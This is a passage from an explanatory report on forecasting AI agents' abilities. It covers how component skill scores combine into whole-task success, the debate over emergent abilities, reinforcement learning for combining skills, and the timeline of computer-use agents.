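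Shared causes of failure also break the multiplication. Take three parts that each succeed 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three succeed 73% of the time. If one cause, such as an unreadable screenshot, is behind every failure, the figure is 90%. If the failures never coincide, it is 70%. In general,

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i p_i,$$

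provided that the $p_i$ come from the same tasks under the same conditions.

In OSWorld-Pro, Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. Treating that as the success rate for each subgoal gives $0.856^{9.2} \approx 24\%$ for whole tasks, less than a third of the true 75.7%. This estimate is too low because one early failure blocks all the later subgoals, which concentrates the missed subgoals in a few tasks. The calculation should instead use the chance of completing a subgoal after reaching it, which is about $0.757^{1/9.2} \approx 97\%$ based on the whole-task score. An agent that had a 97% chance at each subgoal and stopped at its first failure would complete about 86% of all subgoals, almost exactly the share Opus 5 completed.

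This simple chain doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the subgoals but only 74.8% of the tasks, so its failures must come later or block less of the remaining work. Subgoal scores therefore don't reliably rank agents by how much work they finish.

A single hard step can affect the success rate more than all the others combined. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its 30-step tasks because one task in five contains a pop-up that it can't close. The product rule predicts 64% for 60-step tasks. That is right if the extra steps carry their own independent one-in-five risk of such a pop-up, but if they are all routine, the success rate stays at 80%.

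A part can also improve while the whole barely changes. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the share of dragging and pointer-moving steps that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%. Few tasks may have depended on dragging, or Opus 4.7 may have found other ways to do the same thing.

### Swapping in a weaker part

Tests of separate skills can't show how much each one matters to the whole. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, measured this directly by replacing one part of a working agent at a time. They used 600 simulated business tasks in areas such as sales and finance, and divided the agent's decisions among three models. The planner decides whether to search for more tools, use one or stop. The selector picks the tool, and the executor fills in its arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 played all three roles at first, and then a weaker Claude model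 took over one role:

| Role given to the weaker model | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |
| All, as an ordinary single agent | 14% | 26% |

Weakening the planner did the most harm. A bad decision about what to do next can send the agent after the wrong tool or make it stop too early, and a good selector can't repair that. The gap between planning and execution is only 4 points with Haiku and 2 with Sonnet, from one attempt per task, so it isn't certain that weakening the planner does more harm than weakening execution.

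The table also allows a test of multiplication. If each swap multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor, an agent that uses Sonnet for everything should score

$$0.33 \times \frac{0.28}{0.33} \times \frac{0.32}{0.33} \times \frac{0.30}{0.33} \approx 25\%.$$

The actual figure was 26%. For Haiku, the prediction was 10% and the result was 14%. Haiku's result is less dependable because the paper's text gives 29% for the agent before any swap and 5% for Haiku alone, which differ from the figures in its table. With the text's figures, the prediction is 9%. Either way, multiplying the effects of swaps came within about 4 points of the result. This probably works better than multiplying isolated scores because each factor is measured on the full task and so already includes the errors that spread and those the agent repaired.

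Cao and Liu also gave single agents a description of how work is done in each area, along with the tools its tasks require. Opus rose from 33% to 55% and Haiku from 14% to 38%, so Haiku with this help scored higher than Opus without it. A list of component abilities can easily omit this kind of knowledge. Someone estimating how well an agent will do an office job should find out whether it will have the office's written procedures.

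### Robots that have to remember and act

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the success rate on combined tasks with the product of the success rates on their parts. The benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Ten "Mind" tasks require memory and reasoning but only simple movements. Ten "Act" tasks come with exact instructions but require precision or timing. Ten "Mind2Act" tasks require both, such as adding ingredients in a remembered order and then turning down the heat when the pot reaches the right temperature.

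Of the two systems in the table, GPT-6 Astra controls the robot by calling motion tools, and π0.5 is a robot model that learned from demonstrations of these tasks. The product column shows the expected success rate if a combined task required one independent success of each kind.

| System and level | Mind | Act | Product | Mind2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, all levels | 52.7% | 39.0% | 20.6% | 12.0% |
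| Easy | 64% | 44% | 28% | 26% |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| Hard | 44% | 34% | 15% | 3% |
| π0.5, all levels | 3.5% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

For Astra, the product is nearly right on easy tasks and five times too high on hard ones. Each level has only 100 attempts per kind of task, so the individual percentages are rough. The hard combined tasks take longer, about 128 seconds in the demonstrations compared with 71 for the easy ones. The hard tasks have more objects to place or orders to fill, so they need several successes of each kind instead of one.

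π0.5's combined score is nine times the product of its two average scores. Most of its combined successes came from two tasks, weighing produce and assembling meals, and mainly at the easy level, where it could rely on movements it had practiced. Multiplying the averages ignores this unevenness. A system that fails at most tasks but does fairly well on a few that hardly test its weakness can have a combined score much higher than the product.

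Huang and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that Astra failed mostly at physical execution rather than at combining skills it already had. They traced each failed attempt to the first error the robot couldn't undo. Physical execution accounted for 55% of Astra's failures, and only 6–11% of failures in each of the three systems they diagnosed came from not using the result of one action to choose the next. Most attempts ended before that kind of coordination was needed. The three sets also contain different tasks, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of combining skills from the effect of longer or harder work.

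### What a review of 27 papers found

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail and concluded, more pessimistically, that skill at the parts "does not reliably compose into end-to-end success". In one study, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 met individual constraints far more often than it met all of them at once, which it did in only 0.6% of its plans.

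The TravelPlanner result is weak evidence against the product rule. A planner that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would meet all ten in $0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$ of plans. Multiplication therefore predicts a joint score far below the score on each part. To show that skills fail to combine, a study must compare the joint score with the product. The web agents are better evidence against the rule because their tasks stayed the same and only the history grew, much as in Zhao's experiment.

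The review also says that long attempts fail more often than a constant risk of failure would predict. The success curves fitted to METR's data fall more slowly than a constant risk would predict, though this could be because the tasks vary in difficulty. Zhao's chains support the claim, but only for two small models and one kind of task.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe their work as a narrative synthesis, not a systematic review. They excluded papers that reported accuracy without analyzing errors, which probably biases the sample toward failures. Several of the most striking numbers come from GPT-4 and other old models. On TravelPlanner, a stronger reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that used outside programs to check its plans reached about 65%. The review makes a convincing case against treating a component score as a whole-task score, but it doesn't show that component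 scores are useless once they have been multiplied together and corrected.

### Making an estimate before anyone has tested

Suppose the household budget agent has to enter 12 receipts from photographs, and nobody has tested it on this job. A forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. **List the parts and how often the task needs each one.** For each receipt, the agent has to read the amount, choose the right row and enter the figure. The list should also include noticing mistakes and knowing when to stop.
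2. **Measure each part under realistic conditions.** For row choice, that means the real spreadsheet, with the earlier receipts still in the agent's history. Say the rates are 98% for reading, 97% for choosing the row and 99.5% for entering the figure.
3. **Multiply.** One receipt succeeds with probability $0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.995 \approx 0.946$, and all 12 with probability $0.946^{12} \approx 51\%$.
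4. **Adjust for recovery.** If a final check would catch and fix half of the mistakes, the estimate rises to about 72%. Without evidence that the agent really performs such a check, it is safer to stay near 51%.
5. **Look for a step that could fail every time.** If one receipt in the pile is handwritten and the agent can't read handwriting, the other numbers don't matter.
6. **Try the method on a combination that someone has already tested,** preferably with the same model, and see how far off it is.

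The results in this section give a rough idea of the likely error. Odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are convenient for measuring it because a range of odds always converts to percentages between 0 and 100.

| Case | Product predicts | Result | Odds of the result, relative to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0 | 15% | 20.6% | 1.5 times |
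| Sonnet 5.5 in all three roles | 25% | 26% | 1.1 times |
| Astra, easy robot tasks | 28% | 26% | 0.9 times |
| Astra, medium robot tasks | 20% | 7% | 0.3 times |
| Astra, hard robot tasks | 15% | 3% | 0.2 times |
| π0.5, all robot tasks | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9 times |

Dividing and multiplying the estimated odds by six gives a range that includes five of these six results. Six cases, three of them from the same system, are weak evidence for a rule, but this seems reasonable as a rough 80% range until someone collects more. An estimate of 20% becomes a range of 4% to 60%, and an estimate of 90% becomes 60% to 98%. For the receipts, the range is 15% to 86%. The earlier formula for shared failures would give the receipts a minimum of 34%, but it assumes that the measured rates still hold in the full task, and Zhao's experiment is a reason to doubt that.

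The forecaster can then move the estimate within the range. It should be lower if the new task is much longer than the tests of its parts, or if each part has to work many times. It should be higher if the agent can see its mistakes and undo them easily. Component-swap results justify a narrower range, because they come from whole tasks.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) mentions PACE, an alternative to multiplication which predicts agents' benchmark scores from cheap tests that don't involve agents. Such predictions are useful for a new model on a familiar benchmark, but they can't help much with a combination of abilities that no system has attempted, because there are no earlier results to learn from.

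Often the easiest way to improve the estimate is to have the agent try the whole task a few times. If it completed 8 out of 20 piles of receipts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 61%, which is much narrower than the range estimated from the parts.

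## Whether a combined ability arrives suddenly or gradually

If an agent completes 8 of 20 piles of receipts today, the next model might complete 9 or 19. Which is more likely depends partly on how performance on the whole task changes as the component skills improve. Steady gains in those skills can look like a jump in performance on the whole task.

Suppose the household budget needs ten figures and is useful only if all ten are right. If the agent has the same chance of getting each figure right, independently of the others, the product rule gives:

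| Chance of getting one figure right | Average number right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from 5 correct figures to 8 is the largest improvement in the table, but it adds only 11 points in the last column, while going from 9 to 9.9 adds 55. Someone who saw only the last column might think that little changed for years and then the ability appeared.

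### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. In a common example, models were poor at three-digit addition up to a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the idea drew attention partly because dangerous abilities, such as finding serious software vulnerabilities, might appear with as little warning.

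The best-known reply came a year later from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and suppose that the chance of getting one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right rises smoothly with size:

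$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer of $L$ tokens counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly $p^L$. As $p$ rises, accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens in the same answers, roughly $L(1-p)$, falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By writing more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero. A model in the top row of the table has an 82% chance of getting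 none of 200 budgets completely right, so someone using an ordinary test would probably conclude that it can't do the task at all.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice. For one family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives each option. The researchers also created jumps deliberately, using small image models. The models' error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

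Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." This goes well beyond the paper, which says that some claimed jumps were artifacts and that language models may still have emergent abilities. A US congressional committee went further and wrote that the paper had "debunked" the 2022 claim by Wei and colleagues. Yet Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that such scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence."

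### What the reply leaves standing

Users often need the whole answer, as with the expense claims in OSWorld 2.0. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task isn't much more useful than one that can't. In such cases, the jump in usefulness is real, even if a better measure would have shown it coming.

Finding that measure in advance is harder. CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps. Arithmetic is an easy case, since anyone can count correct digits. It's much less clear what to count when testing whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested this by having groups of researchers spend hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans.

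Some jumps also appear under smooth scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve only after training loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one found in models with lower loss but not in those with higher loss, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and argues that the models really reorganized.

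These results are evidence against the idea that scoring explains every apparently sudden jump in ability. But a multiple-choice question may require several skills at once, in which case even the probability of the correct option could stay at chance level until the model has all of them. The dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both emergent abilities and the objection to them.

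### Waiting for the last component

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tracked how a combined ability developed during training. The researchers trained small image generators on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but left out some combinations. After about 20 passes through the data, the model could draw the missing blue shapes that differed from a training example in one property. The ability to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, appeared quite suddenly after about 40 passes. The model had learned rough shapes and sizes early, but it learned color more slowly, which delayed the combined ability.

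When the researchers averaged the scores for shape, color and size, progress looked smooth, but when they multiplied the scores, it looked sudden. They consider the average misleading, while Schaeffer and colleagues consider sharp metrics like the multiplied score misleading. The mathematics is much the same in both papers, and the right score depends on its purpose. The multiplied score suits someone who asked for a small blue triangle and has no use for a small red one, but the average is more useful to a forecaster, who would like to know that only the color is missing.

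To explain the delay, Okawa and colleagues use a simple model in which a combined ability needs all $n$ of its components. At each training step, the system has a probability $p$ of learning each component it still lacks. It learns them independently and never forgets one. The chance that it has the combined ability after $t$ steps, and the time at which that chance reaches a level $P^*$, are

$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n, \qquad t^* = \frac{\ln\big(1 - (P^*)^{1/n}\big)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

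With $p = 1\%$, the formula gives these times:

| Components needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to 50% | Steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

Adding components lengthens the period before the score reaches 10%, but it doesn't make the rise from 10% to 90% any faster. That rise takes 219 steps with one component and 306 with a hundred. It looks steeper with more components on a logarithmic axis, which researchers usually use for model size, because the number of steps grows 22-fold between 10% and 90% with one component and only 1.8-fold with a hundred. So an ability can look sudden because of the axis as well as the score.

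The table also shows that multiplying the number of components by ten adds only about 150 to 230 steps. A system that keeps learning components could therefore gain many combined abilities in a short time. But real components differ in difficulty and often depend on each other, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. They found a similar order of learning, with some exceptions, when they used photographs of faces. In another experiment, with a less helpful choice of training pictures, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this.

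### Ten times the scale for twice as many skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from different assumptions, and their theory suggests that combined abilities arrive more gradually. They assume that understanding any passage of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about passages that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about passages that need both.

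They also assume that the usual scaling laws hold. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The rest, the excess loss, falls by roughly half when the model has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Say a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages.
2. After a tenfold scale-up, it makes mistakes on about 5%.
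3. Join the passages at random into pairs. At most 10% of these double passages contain a mistake, the same share as in step 1.
4. Each double passage needs twice as many skills, which we can group into pairs. The calculation that gave a minimum competence for single skills before the scale-up now gives the same minimum for pairs.

Another tenfold scale-up brings groups of four skills to that level, and a third scale-up brings groups of eight. These gains are minimums, so real models may improve faster. But each step takes about a hundred times the computing power, since it uses ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

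The theory also implies that models do more than repeat combinations they have read. A list of 10,000 skills contains more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for any training text to include. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these groups must be combining skills that it never saw together.

Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence," because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. Their result assumes that skills are mixed at random and that test questions closely track the excess loss, and neither assumption is certain. Their theory also can't predict which field will improve first, because it gives no way to calculate how quickly the loss falls in each.

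### Skill-Mix and what practice adds

In Okawa and colleagues' simple model, a system that has every component ability automatically has the combined ability. An early test called Skill-Mix checked whether language models can combine skills on request. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, by Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, describes the procedure. The tester picks $k$ of 101 language skills and a topic, and the language model has to show all $k$ skills in a text of at most $k - 1$ sentences (one sentence if $k$ is 1). GPT-4 did reasonably well with five or six skills, while the smaller Llama-2-70B struggled with three. Both models are long out of date, but the result fit Arora and Goyal's prediction that larger models can combine more skills.

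Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-2-13B, on texts that GPT-4 had written. The table gives the share of texts that earned full marks:

| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One, two and three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

The first row shows the effect of scoring. The untrained model almost never earned full marks with four skills, but its partial-credit scores hardly fell, at 46%, 50%, 42% and 39%.

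But scoring can't explain the difference between the rows. Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success with one skill but barely changed its success with three, while training on combinations raised success with three skills to 37%. The training combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills, and these tests used others, such as logic and common sense, so the model had apparently learned something general about combining skills.

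### Three experiments with reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training makes successful behavior more likely. Three recent studies examined whether a model that has learned the parts of a task in this way can do the whole task.

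*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) used invented biographies so that a model couldn't know the facts beforehand. The task had two parts, recalling facts from training and reading new facts from a supplied text. A combined question needed both. For example, the text might name a company's new chief editor, while the model had to remember who the editor's business partner was and what that person did. The hardest questions also used a kind of relationship that had never appeared in the training questions.

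The main model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, answered 24% of these hardest questions correctly after learning only the parts from examples. A version trained instead on examples of combined questions answered 90% correctly on familiar patterns but only 18% on the hardest ones. Reinforcement learning on combined questions helped most when the model had learned the parts first. Over three runs, models trained this way averaged 48.8% on the hardest questions, against 31.5% for those that had started with examples of combined questions. Models that had learned only recall or only reading improved much less.

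Reinforcement learning also seems to have added a new way of solving the questions, not just made an existing one more frequent. Even with 512 attempts at each question, the model trained only on the parts didn't match the version that was then trained with reinforcement learning.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on tasks that apply a series of operations to a string of letters. All models were first trained on worked examples with three operations, then given 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and finally tested on unseen combinations of four operations. Scores were 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single operations, and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on three-operation tasks.

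The researchers also removed 8 of the 24 operations from reinforcement learning. Adding them back one at a time, outside any combination, helped little with longer tasks. Adding combinations that used them restored most of the lost performance.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported the same pattern for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A single task was to insert or delete one item in a list or similar structure, and a combined task was to make a series of such changes. Training on single changes gave little or no benefit on mixed series, while training on series improved performance on both. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On these, models trained on the parts were nearly perfect at each part but fell to almost zero on longer versions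 of the whole task.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a model gets a share $\epsilon$ of single steps wrong in training, its chance of failing a task with $T$ steps is at most $C\epsilon$. The factor $C$ measures how poorly the training covers the situations that come up during the task, and it is generally at least $T$. With 1% errors and 20 steps, perfect coverage guarantees a failure rate of no more than 20%. If some situation is five times rarer in training than in the task, $C$ is at least 100, and the 1% error rate on single steps no longer guarantees anything about the whole task, though the model might still succeed.

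### Parts first, then combinations

The studies appear to give opposite advice, since Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching the parts first and the other two recommend combined tasks. Most of the conflict disappears once we separate what a model already knows from what it practices during reinforcement learning:

| Study and test | Before reinforcement learning | After practicing parts | After practicing combined tasks |
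|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, hardest questions | 24% | 28% | 51% |
| Kong and colleagues, four operations | 4.8% | 14.8% | 42.6% |
| He and colleagues, mixed series | Not given as a number | Little or no gain | Clear gain |

In each case, practicing combined tasks helped much more. But a model still has to learn the individual steps. When Kong and colleagues left four operations out of the worked examples, accuracy on unseen three-operation tasks after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%. In the study by He and colleagues, the starting models were general-purpose and could already do many of the single steps.

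Findings on the worked examples still conflict. Kong and colleagues found that examples of combined tasks prepare a model better, even for single operations, while Cheng and colleagues found that they encourage memorizing. One possible reason is that the two teams mean different things by a "part". In the string study, a part was a single operation. In the biography study, a part was already a chain of two to five facts, all from memory or all from the text, so the model had practiced chaining before it saw a combined question.

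All of these results come from small models on artificial tasks with answers a program can check. Leading models have already practiced many kinds of combined task, so the gains could be smaller for them. He and colleagues did see the same pattern in a small trial on the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark, where practice on single calls carried over poorly to requests that needed several. But even practice on combined tasks helped only modestly when the new task required a skill the model hadn't learned.

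Models combine some skills without being trained to, and larger ones seem to combine more, but training for combination can improve this ability a lot in a short time. Kong and colleagues' model went from 5% to 43% without getting any bigger. A jump like that doesn't come from the scoring rule, and trends in model size or component scores wouldn't predict it.

### Signs that a jump may be near

The weakest component is a better guide to a combined ability than the average of its components. Suppose an ability needs ten components, nine of which succeed 99% of the time and one only 10% of the time. The average is 90%, but the combined ability succeeds only 9% of the time. If the weakest component improves to 90%, the average rises by 8 points and the combined success rate jumps to 82%. In Okawa and colleagues' pictures, color was the weak component whose improvement produced this kind of jump.

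Rare successes are another sign, but finding them takes many attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 300 attempts if the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% shows up clearly only on a logarithmic chart. Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to use continuous scores, or very large tests if the score must be all-or-nothing.

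Forecasters can also watch:

- **Smaller combinations.** If models have recently become reliable with two skills and are starting to manage three, four may be next. A model that is good at single skills and poor at pairs is further away, unless someone trains it on combinations.
- **The response to a little training.** Cheng and colleagues took copies of their model at different points while it was learning the parts, and gave each copy reinforcement learning on combined questions. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the model's ordinary score rose only moderately, but the score it could reach after reinforcement learning rose sharply. Only people who can train the model can run this check.
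- **Training loss.** If earlier models gained an ability at a certain loss, a new model approaching that loss may gain it too. This can't help with an ability that no model has yet, and models with the same loss can still differ.
- **What developers are training on.** A company that starts reinforcement learning on whole office tasks could produce a jump that its models' component scores don't suggest.

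Hidden progress doesn't always appear in the measure a forecaster would check first. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) mentions similar gradual progress behind an apparent jump when networks learn parities (whether a set of digits contains an odd number of ones). Forecasters should therefore choose an early sign in advance and check whether it would have predicted a past jump.

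For the ten-figure budget, the indicator to track is the accuracy of single figures. If three successive models get 80%, 86% and 90% of figures right, the error rate is falling by about 30% each time, and the next model should reach 93%. If mistakes are independent, the share of fully correct budgets should be 11%, 22% and 35% for the first three models and about 48% for the next. If single-figure accuracy is as expected but the share of correct budgets is far from 48%, the mistakes aren't independent, and the forecaster needs to find out what they have in common.

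## What a new combination of old abilities says about future progress

Developers could buy tool use and image understanding separately before any company sold an agent that operated a computer. Forecasters disagree about what this history implies for the next combination, such as an agent that keeps a household's accounts for a whole year. It could come quickly, because current models already have unused abilities, or slowly, because getting the parts to work together reliably takes years, as it did with self-driving cars. Computer operation could be a poor guide if the next combination needs an ability that no model has yet. Reasoning from current abilities could itself be a mistake, in which case forecasters should instead ask how difficult the task is and how much data and computing power it requires.

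### Unused ability

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that simple obstacles keep models from using much of their ability. He calls removing these obstacles "unhobbling." Until developers got models to write out their reasoning, for example, models had to answer hard math problems without working through them. He also cites METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with more training, tools and better scaffolds completed nearly 40%.

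Aschenbrenner listed five remaining obstacles. Models had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, couldn't work alone for days, and knew nothing about the user's company. Computer use seemed the easiest to fix, and he expected multimodal models to manage it soon, "in one fell swoop."

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such improvements are worth. They call them post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools or having it choose among several answers. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If $C$ is the computing power used to train a model, and $C'$ is what a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score as the enhanced one, then

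$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute. The gain from tool use on those tests, measured in equivalent training compute, is therefore more than 20-fold.

| Enhancement | Test | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running it |
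|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 times |
| Writing out the reasoning | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Short programming problems | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Math word problems | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.3% | 1 times |

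Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But they ran no experiments of their own, and individual figures can mislead. The gain of over 3,900 was measured on the skill the training targeted, and the same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. A high figure can also mean that extra compute hardly improves performance on that test.

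Forecasters also can't simply multiply the gains. Three fivefold gains would multiply to a 125-fold gain, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains shrink as more techniques are combined on the same task. They had too little data to check this. In one of their examples, a small version of the programming system AlphaCode solved 6.7% of problems, and six successive additions raised this to 12.2%, although three of the six lowered the score.

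The measure is also undefined for computer operation. A language model without a scaffold can't move a cursor, no matter how much compute went into training it, so $C'$ doesn't exist. The review is good evidence that cheap improvements can be large, but it can't be used to quantify how much the ability to operate a computer adds.

### Unreliable joins and missing abilities

A self-driving car has to see the road, predict what other people will do, plan a route and steer. Prototypes could do all of this on ordinary roads long before any company was willing to remove the driver, and many forecasters mistook them for nearly finished products. Similarly, according to The Decoder, ChatGPT could already control a computer through its agent mode before March 2026, but the feature was unreliable and few people used it. The review of 27 papers on agent failures described earlier also gives a pessimistic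 picture of agents.

Anthropic described computer use as mainly lowering "the barrier to AI systems applying their existing cognitive skills," without fundamentally increasing those skills. If that is right, the October 2024 release was important for users but provides little evidence about what models still couldn't do.

Suppose someone measures robots' athletic ability by counting the Olympic sports in which they match human champions. A robot masters downhill skiing, and soon afterwards tennis, gymnastics and swimming, but no team sport or sport in which competitors make physical contact. The four sports it mastered require much the same abilities, and the remaining ones require others, so its rapid successes don't show that it will soon finish the list. Similarly, an agent that learns to operate a spreadsheet, a browser and an image editor has reached three milestones without necessarily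 getting any closer to remembering last month's instructions. A single milestone that requires memory would be more informative than all three.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do a little, but not for tasks it can't do at all. A table of AI's important abilities from 2016 leaves out programming, mathematics, answering questions, and making images. Anyone who had extended its trends would have missed most of what mattered nine years later.

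Erdil makes the same objection to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could take on about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, and that each automated task would become about 15% cheaper. Erdil accepts the estimate if AI amounts only to better versions of today's language models, but expects a decade of progress to bring new abilities that the 20% figure doesn't account for.

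For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil starts from the human brain. It performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, or about $10^{24}$ by the age of 30. Developers can already match that amount of computing and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. What they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations, while AI researchers have probably used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ so far. Erdil assumes that the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between their current total and $10^{45}$. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is

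$$\frac{3}{45-26} \approx 16\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{3}{45-30} = 20\%.$$

Erdil halves the higher figure to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. But the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most $10^{35}$ operations, the same formula would give 33% to 60%.

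This approach can't predict when AI will reach a particular milestone, since the same brain does every human task. It is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. Erdil expects AI to do best where it has plenty of data and where evolution gave people no special advantage, so scientific reasoning should come before perception and movement. The results for GPT-6 Astra fit this prediction well. The model set a record in mathematics but got only 27.5% of the counting questions right on a test of basic vision.

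### How long computer operation took

These views can be tested on computer operation because the release dates of the parts and the combination are known. OpenAI had offered function calling since June 2023 and opened image input to developers on 6 November 2023. VentureBeat reports that developers still had to use separate models for text and images until April 2024, when one request could combine an image with function calls. Anthropic followed a similar path, and its *Release Notes* (2024) date the general release of tool use to 30 May 2024. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) announced the company's own version of computer operation on 23 January 2025.

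| From | To | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Image input for OpenAI's developers | Claude's computer use, 22 October 2024 | 11.5 months |
| Images and function calls in one OpenAI request | Claude's computer use | About 6 months |
| General release of Claude's tool use | Claude's computer use | Just under 5 months |
| Images and function calls in one OpenAI request | OpenAI's agent | About 9 months |
| Claude's computer use | Human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, 20 April 2026 | 18 months |

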